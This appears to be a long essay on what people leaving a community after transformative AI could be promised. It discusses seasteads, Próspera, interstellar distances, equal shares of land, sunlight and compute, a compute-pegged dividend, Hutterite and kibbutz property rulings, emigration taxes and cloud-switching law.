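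People who try to found a new place today usually find that someone already has authority over it. In the late 2010s, an American software engineer named Chad Elwartowski and his partner, Supranee Thepdet, lived on and off for about three months in a seastead, a home at sea meant to lie beyond any government's reach. It was a fibreglass pod about 20 feet across, on a steel pillar off Phuket, Thailand. Lynch's *Chasing Utopia, Startup Style* recounts that the Thai authorities accused the couple of intending to injure the nation, an offence that can carry the death penalty. They fled, and the navy towed the pod ashore.

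The couple said they had been outside Thailand's territorial waters, and the pod was about 12 nautical miles out, where those waters end. But under the law of the sea, a coastal state also has jurisdiction over artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, so being outside territorial waters would not have settled the matter in their favour. Farther out, no state may claim the sea as its territory, but anyone founding a settlement there still needs food, spare parts and a port that will let them land.

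Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, began with the government's permission as a ZEDE, a type of zone that could have its own taxes, courts and security services. Its backers include the investor Peter Thiel. According to la diaria's *Próspera*, its website claims more than 500 active companies and 1,700 residents from 40 countries. The zones angered many Hondurans. Lynch reports that in 2021 the United Nations' representatives in the country warned that Afro-Indigenous people without official title to their land could lose it if the zones expanded.

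Xiomara Castro won the presidency that year after promising to repeal the ZEDE law, and Congress repealed it in 2022. In September 2024, the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional from the beginning, as though the law had never existed. La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reports that two years later the companies still operate, but without the legal framework that attracted them. Próspera's chief executive argues that the law promised a transition of at least ten years and that investment treaties protect existing investors for at least fifty.

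The dispute escalated on September 21, 2026, when Honduras's attorney general filed a criminal complaint accusing two people linked to the zone of treason and usurping public functions, for allegedly continuing to act as its officials. The company behind Próspera is not a party to the complaint. According to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026), the company responded by proposing talks to establish which rules now apply to it.

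Its investors are also seeking compensation from Honduras through ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. They once sought as much as $10.7 billion but now ask for about $1.63 billion (Simson, *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras*, 2026). In April, the tribunal refused to consider Honduras's objections separately from the rest of the case (Mealey's, *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal*, 2026). Honduras had left ICSID in 2024, during the dispute. A new conservative government has since rejoined (LatinNews, *Honduras rejoins WB investment dispute panel*, 2026).

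An investor who wins such a case gets money, but money can't restore the rules that someone moved to Próspera to live under. A new community inside another state's territory lasts only as long as that state tolerates it, and elections can end that tolerance within a few years. It isn't obvious that they shouldn't, since Hondurans had their own reasons for wanting one law across their country.

### Leaving by spaceship

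In space, a founder could get much farther from existing governments, but the trip could take decades or longer. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, so getting there would take 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light. The fastest spacecraft so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, has reached less than a thousandth of the speed of light.

A woman who left at 30 would be 72 when she arrived, or less than three months younger after accounting for relativistic time dilation. Sharp recommends a right of return so that emigrants don't lose their families for good, but if the woman turned back as soon as she arrived, she would be 114 when she got home.

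The energy she would need is also large. A ship of mass m at speed v has a kinetic energy of

(γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At a tenth of light speed, a ship has about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy per kilogram. Getting a 100-tonne ship to that speed would therefore take roughly 7% of the energy the world now uses in a year, even if its engines wasted nothing, and the ship would have to shed the same amount to stop. That might be a small amount of energy for a civilisation that had spread through the solar system, but not for someone with no savings.

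The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away. At the same speed, the journey would take 25 million years, some eighty times as long as our species has existed. To arrive herself, a leaver would have to travel frozen, as the plan for an AI-free galaxy suggests, or as data from which machines could rebuild her. Otherwise, only her descendants would arrive.

Beyond that, the expansion of the universe puts some places permanently out of reach. Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours together, but the space between such groups is growing, and the expansion is speeding up. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the *event horizon* as the distance that light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, an image of very distant galaxies, are already beyond it. A ship that left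 today could never reach them, although we can still see the light they emitted long ago.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calls the part of the universe we can still influence the affectable universe. It extends about 16.5 billion light years and contains around 20 billion galaxies, about 5% of those we can observe. Reaching its edge would require travelling at the speed of light. A ship that kept to a tenth of that speed could go a tenth as far, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, it would have about a thousandth as many galaxies to choose from, or 20 million. A ship that coasted would reach even fewer, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows it relative to the galaxies it passes.

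This frontier is closing slowly. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion, or four galaxies. By the time the woman in the settlement is thirty, three centuries from now, about 1,200 galaxies out of 20 billion will have moved out of reach, so cosmic expansion gives nobody a good reason to rush. Unless there are rules against it, owners could close the frontier to her far sooner than expansion will.

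The expansion of the universe could also give the AI-free galaxy the isolation it needs, but only after a very long time. If its nearest inhabited neighbours were about 54 million light years away, as far as the Virgo Cluster is from us, they would stay within reach for something like 100 billion years. To be left alone sooner, the galaxy's inhabitants would have to rely on their neighbours to keep away and on someone to enforce this, which distance makes harder.

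### What can one person be promised?

A guarantor could promise a single person entry to an open city. The guarantor would need at least one city with a standing duty to admit her and a vehicle to take her there. If the city is in the same solar system, she can arrive with most of her life ahead of her and go back if she regrets leaving.

Nobody could promise her a new colony in the same way. Estimates of how many people a ship to another star would need vary widely. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that 98 could be enough for a voyage to Proxima Centauri lasting thousands of years, if the crew followed strict rules about who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith had recommended at least 14,000 in 2014. Frozen embryos might reduce the number needed for genetic diversity, and machines might reduce the number needed for work, but most people would still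 want company. A guarantor could at most offer one person a place on a ship once enough others have signed up.

Normalcy also depends on other people. A woman can decide alone not to upload her mind, but she can't live in an ordinary town without neighbours who want one too, and a few thousand people could not maintain all the institutions that existed before AGI. This is why the proposal for an AI-free galaxy first suggests a single galaxy for everyone who chooses it.

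The same essay also proposes letting groups of 100 found AI-free galaxies. It assumes about ten reachable galaxies per living person and sets the minimum anyone should control at a thousandth of an equal share. Each person would therefore control at least a hundredth of a galaxy, and 100 people could pool their shares to get a whole one. Ord's count gives only two or three galaxies per person, so about 400 people would need to pool their minimum shares.

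Open cities could make such groups easier to form. A guarantor could keep a confidential register of people who want to start a new community. One dissenter from each of 400 settlements could then leave alone, meet the others in the city and set out with them from there. The woman would not have to recruit anyone at home, and the elders would not have to know of her plans until she had left.

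## How much land, energy or compute would a leaver need?

An open city could admit the woman from the settlement and still leave her destitute. How much she should arrive with depends on the guarantor's aim. It could be bare survival, meaning enough food, water, warmth and air to keep her alive; independence, meaning a decent life that she can keep without anyone's permission; the means to found a lasting community with other people; or an equal share of everything there is. She would learn almost nothing from a promise of "enough", because a human body runs on about 100 watts of food, while an equal share of the Sun's output would be about 46 million billion watts.

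### The power to say no

The best-developed case for independence is an argument about jobs in Widerquist's *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2008). Widerquist asks what a person needs before her dealings with others count as voluntary. He distinguishes the right to say no, which the law gives to anyone who is not a slave, from the power to say no, which takes resources. A worker without property can turn down any particular job, but she can't turn down all of them and still eat. Widerquist retells Amartya Sen's story of Kader Mia, who went looking for work in a riot-torn part of Dhaka in 1944 because his children had no food. His wife had warned him not to go, and a mob killed him. Nobody had ordered him to go, but it would be odd to call his trip voluntary.

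Having several employers to choose from does not solve the problem. Widerquist imagines a man in the sea who can swim to an island without help. Ten people own the whole shore, and each will let him land only if he agrees to work for them. Competition among the ten may get him better terms, but he will still have to work for one of them. The woman in the settlement is in much the same position if her neighbours own every habitable place.

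Some libertarians deny that anybody is forcing the swimmer. Israel Kirzner and Jan Narveson hold that the owner of the only waterhole in a desert may set any terms he likes, because nature, not the owner, made the traveller thirsty. Widerquist replies that the swimmer needs only to be left alone, not thrown a rope, because he could save himself if the owners' property claims didn't stop him.

Even if private property meets Nozick's condition of leaving nobody worse off on balance, Widerquist thinks it is paternalistic to force people into an economy for their own good, and that libertarians should dislike this more than anyone. He says New York could check whether people really are better off by reserving enough land in Queens for everyone who would rather not take part in the economy. If nobody wanted the land, Nozick would be right about New Yorkers, but Widerquist expects that demand would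 far exceed what the city could supply.

None of this proves that society owes anyone an exit option. Widerquist says that a society could instead stop claiming that its economy rests on voluntary trade and defend it on other grounds, such as mutual obligation. Giving up the appeal to voluntary choice would weaken the case for Nozick's and Scott Alexander's schemes, because both writers defend harsh communities on the ground that their members choose to stay.

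To judge how good the alternative has to be, Widerquist borrows a test from the political theorist Stuart White's reading of G. A. Cohen, on which a person is forced to do something if her alternative is "thoroughly bad in an absolute sense". He measures badness by need rather than contentment, because people who have always gone without often learn to want little. For example, a woman raised on rations might say that a bunk and more rations would suit her.

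He draws his list of needs from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and from Len Doyal and Ian Gough, whose lists largely agree, and sorts the needs into three groups. People need what keeps them alive and healthy. They need access to other people who are willing to know them, so a well-stocked hut a thousand miles from anyone would not be enough. They also need some resources to live by their own idea of a good life, but it is hard to say how much is enough, since more would always help.

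Widerquist estimates how much income a person needs by looking for signs of economic distress. He cites research by Sharif on poor families in developing countries, which shows that when wages fall below a certain point, whole families, including children, give up rest and work longer hours to feed themselves. An income safely above that point leaves a person some money to spend on whatever she thinks matters. In a rich country, it would have to cover rent on a basic but safe apartment, an adequate diet, clothes and transport, with enough left over that people show no signs of distress. Disabled people would need more. The estimate also assumes that the state provides schools, health care, roads and public spaces, which a leaver would have to pay for if she moved somewhere without them.

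### Money, goods or land?

A guarantor could provide this in cash, in goods such as housing and food, or in raw resources that people work themselves. Widerquist prefers cash, paid regularly and without conditions. With goods, a person can't accept a slightly worse room to eat slightly better, and the goods may mark her as a charity case.

He has three objections to raw resources. The first is expense. Homesteads might have worked in the 1860s, when the United States had plenty of land and little industry. But when he wrote, 40,000 people sought a bed in New York's homeless shelters every night, and he thought the rent on enough land to support one of them directly would go a long way towards supporting nearly all of them. Second, the majority can use land as a punishment, by telling people who won't cooperate that they are free to go and struggle in some remote spot. Third, working the land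 might take a commitment of many years, when a person may need a way out for only a few months.

These are good reasons in New York, and Widerquist limits his preference for cash to "a modern, industrial economy". Cash is useful only if somebody will sell. The ten owners of the island could refuse the swimmer's money or ask for all of it, and a founder halfway to another star would have nobody to buy from.

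Sen's term for what is missing in these cases is trade-independent security, which is what a person could consume if she traded with nobody. Widerquist thinks people can be free without it, because buying bread with an unconditional income doesn't put anyone under the baker's orders. This seems right in a city with a hundred bakers, but wrong in a sealed city with one air supply, whose owner could set conditions for breathing just as an employer sets conditions for wages.

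Competition among sellers doesn't help much either when supply is fixed. If a guarantor gave every leaver money for rent and the amount of habitable land stayed the same, landlords would capture some of the money by raising rents. Bread is different because bakers can meet higher demand by baking more.

Transformative AI might also weaken Widerquist's objection about expense. Land is a costly way to support someone largely because one person with a spade produces far less from it than an industrial economy does. Machines that could farm, build and repair would narrow that gap, although a leaver who had them would still face the remoteness and the long commitment.

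So the form of the share should depend on where she is going. In an open city, cash would do for most things, so long as the guarantor supplied air, water and power directly or stopped their owners from cutting her off. People founding a colony would need the land, energy and machines themselves. (Whether she could take any of these with her from the settlement is a further problem.)

### Dividing up the Earth and the Sun

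There are about 8.3 billion people alive in 2026. The table divides some of what exists equally among them, using rounded standard figures.

| Resource | Total | Equal share per person |
|---|---|---|
| All land, including Antarctica | 149 million km² | 1.8 hectares |
| Farmland, including pasture | 48 million km² | 0.58 hectares |
| Cropland only | 15.7 million km² | 0.19 hectares |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts | 21 megawatts |
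| The Sun's whole output | 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts |

The world has 14.9 billion hectares of land. An equal split among 8.3 billion people would give each person about 1.8 hectares, or roughly two and a half football pitches, although much of the land is ice, desert or mountainside.

In 2016, Christian Peters and colleagues estimated that a diet without meat requires about 0.13 to 0.14 hectares of American farmland per person, and that the typical American diet requires a little over one hectare. An equal share of the world's cropland would therefore feed a vegetarian if the soil were as good as America's. But an equal share of all farmland, including pasture, would support only about half of the typical American diet.

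Energy is far more plentiful. The Earth catches sunlight as a disc with the planet's radius would, and each square metre facing the Sun above the atmosphere receives 1,361 watts:

π × (6.371 × 10⁶ m)² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W

An equal share of the sunlight that reaches Earth, divided among 8.3 billion people, would be 21 million watts each. People now use between 2 and 3 kilowatts on average, counting factories and transport as well as homes, so that share is roughly 7,000 to 10,000 times present use.

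Most of that is out of reach in practice. About half the sunlight gets through to the ground, 29% of the Earth's surface is land, and a good solar panel turns about a fifth of what hits it into electricity:

21 MW × 0.5 × 0.29 × 0.2 ≈ 0.6 MW

Even this would mean covering every field, forest and town with solar panels. Covering just 1% of the land would still give each person about 6 kilowatts of electricity, at least twice what they now use in all forms of energy.

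One person's equal share of the Sun's whole output is about a quarter of all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, or around 2,000 times as much energy as humanity now uses. Collecting it would require an enormous number of solar collectors in space. An equal share could be two billion times larger if the people dividing the energy count the Sun's whole output rather than only the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Counting other stars would increase the share further, while population growth would reduce it.

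Compute is harder to divide because people have to build it first. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used several methods to estimate how much computing power would match a human brain. Most of his estimates fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and he thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and uses around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's cooling and other equipment. If 10¹⁵ is enough, the 6 kilowatts from the solar panels could run enough chips to match about four brains. If it takes 10¹⁷, matching one brain would require about 140 kilowatts.

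The world has far too few AI chips to use that power. Around the start of 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15 million H100s, or one for every 550 people. An equal share would have been about 2 × 10¹² operations per second, below even Carlsmith's low figure. The stock of chips is growing fast, so this comparison will soon be out of date.

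A brain's worth of compute might not be worth much to the woman anyway. If Restrepo is right about wages, a guarantor that gave her the compute needed to replace her would be giving her a second wage. That would help her a lot if one wage nearly covered her rent, but very little if land had become so expensive that one wage covered only a hundredth of her rent.

### Why plenty can still be too little

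In 2009, the British designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials. He had taken apart a £3.94 toaster and found about 400 parts. His own took nine months and nearly £1,200, and it failed within seconds when he plugged it into the mains. He had enough iron ore and energy, but his share of the world's raw materials did not include the mines, refineries and factories that other people use to make toasters cheaply.

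A colony would have the same trouble with everything it uses. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has around 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Colonists could take a large stock of computers, but once those began to fail, they would depend on whoever would sell them more.

How many people does it take to avoid this? The estimates differ enormously, mainly because they ask different questions:

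- Anamaria Berea and colleagues (2023) simulated a mining settlement on Mars and found that it could keep going with 22 people, but they assumed regular supplies from Earth.
- Jean-Marc Salotti (2020) assumed that supplies had stopped. He compared the hours of work that survival on Mars would take with the hours the settlers would have. A larger group can share its tools and specialise, so each member has less to do, and he found that the hours balanced at 110 people. They would live with fairly simple technology.
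- The novelist Charles Stross asked in 2010 how many people it would take to maintain our present level of technology. He guessed at least 100 million.

The figures of 98 and 14,000 people for a voyage to another star are based mostly on avoiding inbreeding. A group large enough to avoid it could still be unable to make a light bulb.

Even a simple way of life needs a minimum number of people. For centuries, the inhabitants of St Kilda, a group of islands far off the west coast of Scotland, lived by farming and catching seabirds. Many emigrated, and by 1930 only 36 were left, too few of them fit enough for the heavy work. They asked the British government to take them to the mainland. They still had as much land as ever, and more per person, but their way of life ended partly because other islanders had used their freedom to leave.

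Machines could bring these numbers down a long way, since Salotti and Stross were both counting human workers. If AI systems can do the work of engineers, a colony might need only a few families and a very large amount of equipment, instead of Stross's 100 million people. A 1980 NASA study designed a Moon factory that would build copies of itself from local rock. The engineers expected it to make more than 90% of its own parts, and they thought it might be easier to send the rest, such as microchips, from Earth. Those missing parts matter much more to a colony that wants to be independent than to one that only wants to save money, because whoever supplies them can stop the whole factory by withholding them.

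The colony's neighbours could also outgrow it. Scott Alexander's introduction to the AI 2040 scenario, *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), compares two countries that start out equal, one growing by 150% a year and the other by 100%. After ten years the first is about nine times as large ((2.5/2)¹⁰) and could easily crush the second. A colony that chose not to grow would fall behind much faster. Rodriguez and Cox, who also present the scenario, describe an economy that roughly doubles every year. If a colony and its neighbour began at the same size and only the neighbour grew at that rate, the colony would be about a thousandth of its neighbour's size after ten years.

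How much a lasting community needs depends on how much its neighbours have and who restrains them. Its neighbours' wealth might not matter to a colony of contented farmers who want nothing from outside and whom the guarantor can protect. But it would matter if they ever had to bid against those neighbours for land or spare parts. The grab for space resources that Forethought warns about could also let a neighbour dominate them without military action. A leaver who only wants a decent life in an open city is less exposed, but her neighbours will still bid up her rent.

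### A dividend pegged to compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, contains the most detailed recent proposal for giving people a growing income after AI takes their jobs. It tells a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends the policies in the story, including the dividend that would provide this income, and regards the effects it depicts as predictions. The dividend amounts are therefore what the group expects if governments adopt the whole plan.

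In the scenario, AI systems become able to do most white-collar jobs in the 2030s, and the American government responds with a "citizen's dividend". According to Astral Codex Ten, most other goods become so cheap that the government pegs the payment to compute. The dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million a year in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports different figures from the scenario, starting at $45,000 in 2032 and reaching $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. It also reports that fees for permits to run compute and robots fund the dividend, which goes to American adults. Adults in other countries, except China, would get an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035.

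For an American, the first payment would already be more than survival requires. The official US poverty line for someone living alone is about $16,000 a year, and $25,000 would cover Widerquist's apartment, food, clothes and transport in much of the country, though perhaps not medical bills. Elsewhere, $1,200 a year is $3.29 a day, and the World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. According to a comment on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, the foreign payments are smaller only because the authors thought this more plausible.

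It is harder to say what $1.6 million would buy. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that real GDP is a good guide to which of two countries is better off today, but a poor guide to which of two technological futures would be better to live in. A deflation-adjusted dividend could mislead in the same way. If America's roughly 270 million adults each received $1.6 million, the total would be about $430 trillion a year, more than three times what the world now produces. Factories might well produce furniture and medicine worth that much at today's prices, but they couldn't produce more coastline. A leaver whose main expense was somewhere to live might therefore be much less than 64 times richer than in 2033.

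Unlike a fixed income, a payment pegged to compute grows as the machines multiply, which gives the recipient some protection against falling behind as the economy grows.

The payments would still depend on other people's permission, because the government could stop them. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* grants that transfers to people who produce nothing could in principle continue forever. Rich people pay their taxes today partly because the legal system punishes those who don't, and that arrangement could last. But someone might understandably want a firmer guarantee than the continued cooperation of the wealthy.

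Thubron (2026), in *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2024 that everyone get a slice of a future model's compute to use, resell or donate. A leaver's slice would presumably run in somebody else's data centre, whose operator could switch it off.

The dividend would be least useful to people who wanted to found an independent community, even though a thousand Americans could pool $1.6 billion a year. Under the plan, chips may go only to licensed data centres that foreign auditors can inspect, and AI-assisted industry must stay inside closely monitored zones. These rules have a serious purpose, since a hidden data centre could train a dangerous AI. But they would prevent a group that moved to a remote island from taking its own chips or building its own automated factories there. The group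 could buy what it needed from suppliers in the zones for as long as they were willing to sell.

The dividend is not an equal share either. In 2035, on Benzinga's figures, an American adult would receive a hundred times as much as an adult in most other countries, and people who owned AI companies would also receive the companies' profits. The permanent underclass that *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to would be rich by the standards of 2026. Its members could be secure, comfortable and free to refuse any job, while other people owned the galaxies.

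So the dividend would meet the survival standard for Americans from the start, and come close to independence as long as the government kept paying. For now, the closest existing programme is the small one Thubron describes, which pays $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost jobs or pay to AI. Neither would help the woman in the settlement if the elders collected the money on her behalf.

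## Can a leaver take their share with them?

Even if the elders took none of the woman's dividend, she might be unable to take anything else with her when she left the settlement. Its charter could make her an equal owner of the farms, the power plant and the air, but give her no right to remove or sell any part of them. Religious and socialist communes have run on such terms for generations, and some members have gone to court over them.

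### The Hutterites' common property

The Hutterites are an Anabaptist church whose members live in farming colonies of about a hundred people in Canada and the northern United States. The judgment in *Wipf v. The Queen* (1973), a Canadian tax case, quotes the church's 1950 constitution, under which a new member gives the colony everything she owns or later inherits and promises to work for it without pay. If she leaves, or the colony expels her, she takes nothing, not even what she brought in.

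Several men from the Interlake Colony in Manitoba challenged these terms in *Hofer v. Hofer*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1970. They had joined another faith, and the church and then the colony had expelled them. They asked the courts to declare that they were still members of the church, to close the colony, and to divide its assets equally among the seven men on both sides of the case, all of whom had signed the colony's articles of association.

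The expelled men lost at trial, on appeal and in the Supreme Court. Justice Ritchie accepted that the colony was a prosperous farm, but held that it was an arm of the church and that no member had a right to its profits. Chief Justice Cartwright reached the same result mainly because the men had agreed in writing to the forfeiture. Leslie Green's *Rights of Exit* cites the case as upholding the group's religious autonomy.

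Justice Pigeon dissented. He thought that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church may not make rules that take it away from its members. In his view, a man who would lose his home, his livelihood and the product of a lifetime's unpaid work was about as close to being unable to change his faith as anyone could be.

Cartwright's argument is strongest for an adult who joins from outside and has somewhere else to live, and weaker for people born in a colony, who own nothing when they sign and have never supported themselves elsewhere. In a *Book Review* of a study of the Hutterites, the legal scholar Alvin Esau (2013) mentions that formal schooling in some colonies used to end at 15.

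But the men Pigeon sided with were asking for the colony's liquidation, which would have ended a way of life for everybody who wanted to keep it. It would also have divided the assets among seven men, with no separate shares for their wives and children. To help the men without destroying the colony, a court would have needed a rule for a smaller payment, and the articles contained none.

Canadian courts have since protected members against unfair expulsion, but that protection does not give them a share. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer* (1992) began with a dispute over the patent on a hog feeder. Daniel Hofer Sr. refused to stop making his version, and then refused to eat and worship alone as punishment. The colony told him that he had expelled himself. The Supreme Court would not enforce the expulsion, because the colony had not given him proper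 notice or a fair chance to respond. But it left the colony free to sue for the property that he and his supporters had been accumulating. Hofer could stay in the colony, but if he left, he would probably take nothing with him.

Some former members have sued their colonies for years of unpaid labour. Esau would like the old precedents to survive but doubts that they are safe, because courts that care about individual autonomy may come to see expulsion without compensation as unfair.

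Hutterite colonies do divide their property when they want to. Once a colony grows too large, it buys land and equipment for a daughter colony, and part of the population moves there. According to Esau, saving for the next division drives a colony's economy. So if her colony chooses to split and she keeps the faith, a Hutterite can leave the farm where she grew up and still have a house, a job and a share of the machinery. The woman in the settlement would need a similar endowment without either condition.

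### Why skilled members stayed in the kibbutz

Israel's kibbutzim, which Nozick used to gauge the demand for socialism, shared equally and kept growing for over half a century. A commune that does this would be expected to lose its best earners, since they could make more elsewhere, a problem Abramitzky calls "brain drain" in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off*.

The economist Ran Abramitzky argues in *The Limits of Equality* (2005) that common property helped hold kibbutzim together. Under the bylaws, members handed over their income and assets, could not accept gifts from outside, and could not divide the property even if the kibbutz dissolved. Members did not own their homes, and anyone who left gave up their share of the factories, fields and swimming pool.

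His model treats this common property as a bond that members post when they join and lose if they leave. If everyone in the kibbutz receives the same income c, a member stays when

u(c + K) ≥ p × u(θH) + (1 − p) × u(θL)

Here K is the value of the common property to each member, and p is her chance of earning the high income θH outside rather than the low income θL. The function u converts money into wellbeing. Each extra shekel adds less wellbeing than the last, so she will accept a lower average income in return for less risk.

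An invented example shows how letting members take their share with them would change their incentive to stay. Suppose a skilled engineer is certain to earn 100 outside, the kibbutz pays everyone 70, and the common property is worth 40 to her. She stays, because staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. If the property's value to her falls to 20, staying is worth only 90 and she leaves. But if she could take the original 40 with her, leaving would be worth 140, and no increase in the property's value would persuade her to stay, because it would raise the value of staying and leaving equally.

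A debt crisis in the mid-1980s hit some kibbutzim much harder than others and sharply reduced what their members would lose by leaving. Abramitzky used this difference to test the argument. He followed 3,769 people from Israel's 1983 census to its 1995 census to compare those who left with those who stayed, and he also collected data on each kibbutz's wealth, membership and degree of equality.

Exit from kibbutzim rose sharply after the crisis, and those who left had better earning prospects than those who stayed. Kibbutzim that remained wealthy kept more of their equality. Others began to pay members different amounts, and some became ordinary capitalist neighbourhoods that were still called kibbutzim. Membership stabilised after these reforms. In a revised version, Abramitzky (2007) concludes that greater wealth both reduced exit and supported equal sharing.

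Abramitzky argues that a loss of faith in socialism alone does not explain why equality lasted so long, why it gave way when it did, or why it gave way in some kibbutzim and not in others. A harder objection is that the crisis also made daily life worse in the indebted kibbutzim, so some people may have left for that reason and not because they had less common property to lose. The model counts both as a fall in the value of staying, but the difference matters to a guarantor because a portable share would fix only forfeiture.

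In return for the forfeiture, members got insurance against illness, disability and the decline of their trades, because an average kibbutz shared equally among about four hundred people. In a late-1960s survey of more than a thousand members, economic security ranked second among their aims, after establishing a just society. If the engineer can take out her share as soon as she learns that she will be a high earner, the kibbutz can't afford to insure the members who turn out to be low earners.

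### Governments that charged people to leave

Germany's flight tax began as a defence against capital flight. In December 1931, during a financial crisis, Heinrich Brüning's government imposed a 25% tax on the assets of emigrants who owned more than 200,000 Reichsmarks or earned more than 20,000 a year. It was a tax on the rich, and few people paid it.

The Nazis kept the tax rate the same but lowered the asset threshold to 50,000 Reichsmarks in 1934, and their persecution of Jews drove many people into paying. Revenue rose from about 1 million Reichsmarks in the fiscal year beginning in 1932 to more than 340 million in the one beginning in 1938.

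Emigrants lost even more when they took the rest abroad. They had to change their money through a state-owned bank, which from June 1938 kept about 90% of it. A family with 100,000 Reichsmarks would have paid 25,000 in flight tax, then received foreign currency worth about 7,500 for the other 75,000, before counting the special levies on Jewish property. Many countries were reluctant to admit refugees who could not support themselves, so losing its savings could also stop a family from being admitted elsewhere.

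In August 1972 the Soviet Union ordered emigrants with a higher education to repay the state for their studies. Most of those affected were Jews who hoped to move to Israel, and the bill could come to many years' salary. After protests abroad, the government stopped collecting it in 1973. The American Congress still passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment in 1974, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that charged more than a "nominal" tax on emigration.

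Neither government forbade these people to leave, so both could claim to respect the formal right of exit. Brüning's tax is the more worrying precedent for anyone designing a lasting scheme, because he probably did not foresee what it would become. If a permanent rule lets host communities charge people for leaving, later leaders can use it against people its authors never had in mind.

### What does a leaver owe?

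A host community can still make the repayment argument in good faith. The settlement fed and taught the woman for eighteen years on the understanding that she would do the same for others. If its best-trained young people leave as soon as they finish, those who remain will have paid to train a doctor they don't have, and they may stop training doctors. A community that holds land in common also has reason to resist portable shares, since richer outsiders could buy them from departing members until no common land was left.

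Scott Alexander's tax on opportunistic movers tries to answer the complaint about schooling. His example is a couple who settle in a high-tax community for its schools, then return to a cheaper one when their children have grown up. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* first proposes that they subsidise the old community after they leave. But the same rule would make a lesbian who had fled a conservative Christian colony send money to the people who oppressed her, so Alexander suggests the common government could keep the tax instead.

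That change makes the tax no longer insulting, but it also removes most of the justification for it, because the community that paid for the schools gets nothing back and the tax can only discourage people from moving. An official would also have to distinguish opportunists from refugees, whose records may look the same because both used the schools and then left.

It makes more sense to ask who agreed to the bargain. Alexander's couple chose the community for its schools, so it seems fair to hold them to it. The woman did not choose to be born in the settlement or to have the tutor the elders picked for her. Parents spend a great deal on children who then move away, and few people think the children must repay them before leaving.

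If adults do owe something, it matters a lot when they have to pay. The Soviet graduate had to pay before she could go. A British graduate with a government student loan can emigrate first and then repay a percentage of her earnings above a threshold. She still owes money, but nobody can use the debt to keep her in the country.

Transformative AI would make even this gentler arrangement difficult. If a leaver's labour is worth little, she has no wages to repay from, so any charge would come out of the land, energy or compute she needs to live on. The guarantor would have to protect some minimum share from every claim by the host community. The community's claim might also shrink, because an AI tutor costs far less than eighteen years of human teachers.

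### Three ways to hold compute

A leaver whose share is partly compute might own chips outright. She might hold a claim on what other people's chips earn, such as a dividend. Or she might have the right to run her own work on somebody else's machines, as in Sam Altman's idea, often called universal basic compute.

Her own chips would be the hardest for anyone else to take back. A standard server with eight Nvidia H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so she could get it onto a ship. But it draws around 10 kilowatts at full load, and she would leave behind the building that powered and cooled it and the technicians who repaired it. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, roughly as it has for AI chips, then after a ten-year voyage a new server at the same price would be sixteen times as powerful as hers.

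A person who leaves can keep a dividend only if the rules allow it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, and a resident who moves to Oregon for good stops receiving it. The American government, however, will send a retired citizen's Social Security pension to most countries. If the settlement paid its residents a dividend on Alaskan terms, the woman would lose hers if she left for good.

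A compute share held as time on other people's machines is useful wherever the leaver has a connection and the operator honours her account. If she moved to an open city on the same planet, she might notice no change in her access. An exchange with a data centre on Earth would take at least two and a half seconds from the Moon and could take 45 minutes from Mars. From Proxima Centauri, she would wait more than eight years for the answer to a question. A share of this kind, however large, would be practically worthless to people founding a colony around another star.

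If the operator closed her account, she could also lose thirty years of medical records, correspondence and designs, along with an AI adviser tailored to her. If all of it sat on machines that the settlement controlled, the elders could offer to return it on condition that she came home.

### Switching clouds in Europe

European Union law already deals with a commercial version of this problem. Businesses that rent computing from a cloud provider have often found it slow and expensive to move to another, partly because providers charged them for taking their own data out. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives these customers a right to switch.

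A provider may require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to move to a competitor or to their own machines. It then normally has thirty days to complete the move. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months but must explain why. The customer then gets at least another thirty days to retrieve data before the provider erases it. For now, providers may charge no more than the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all.

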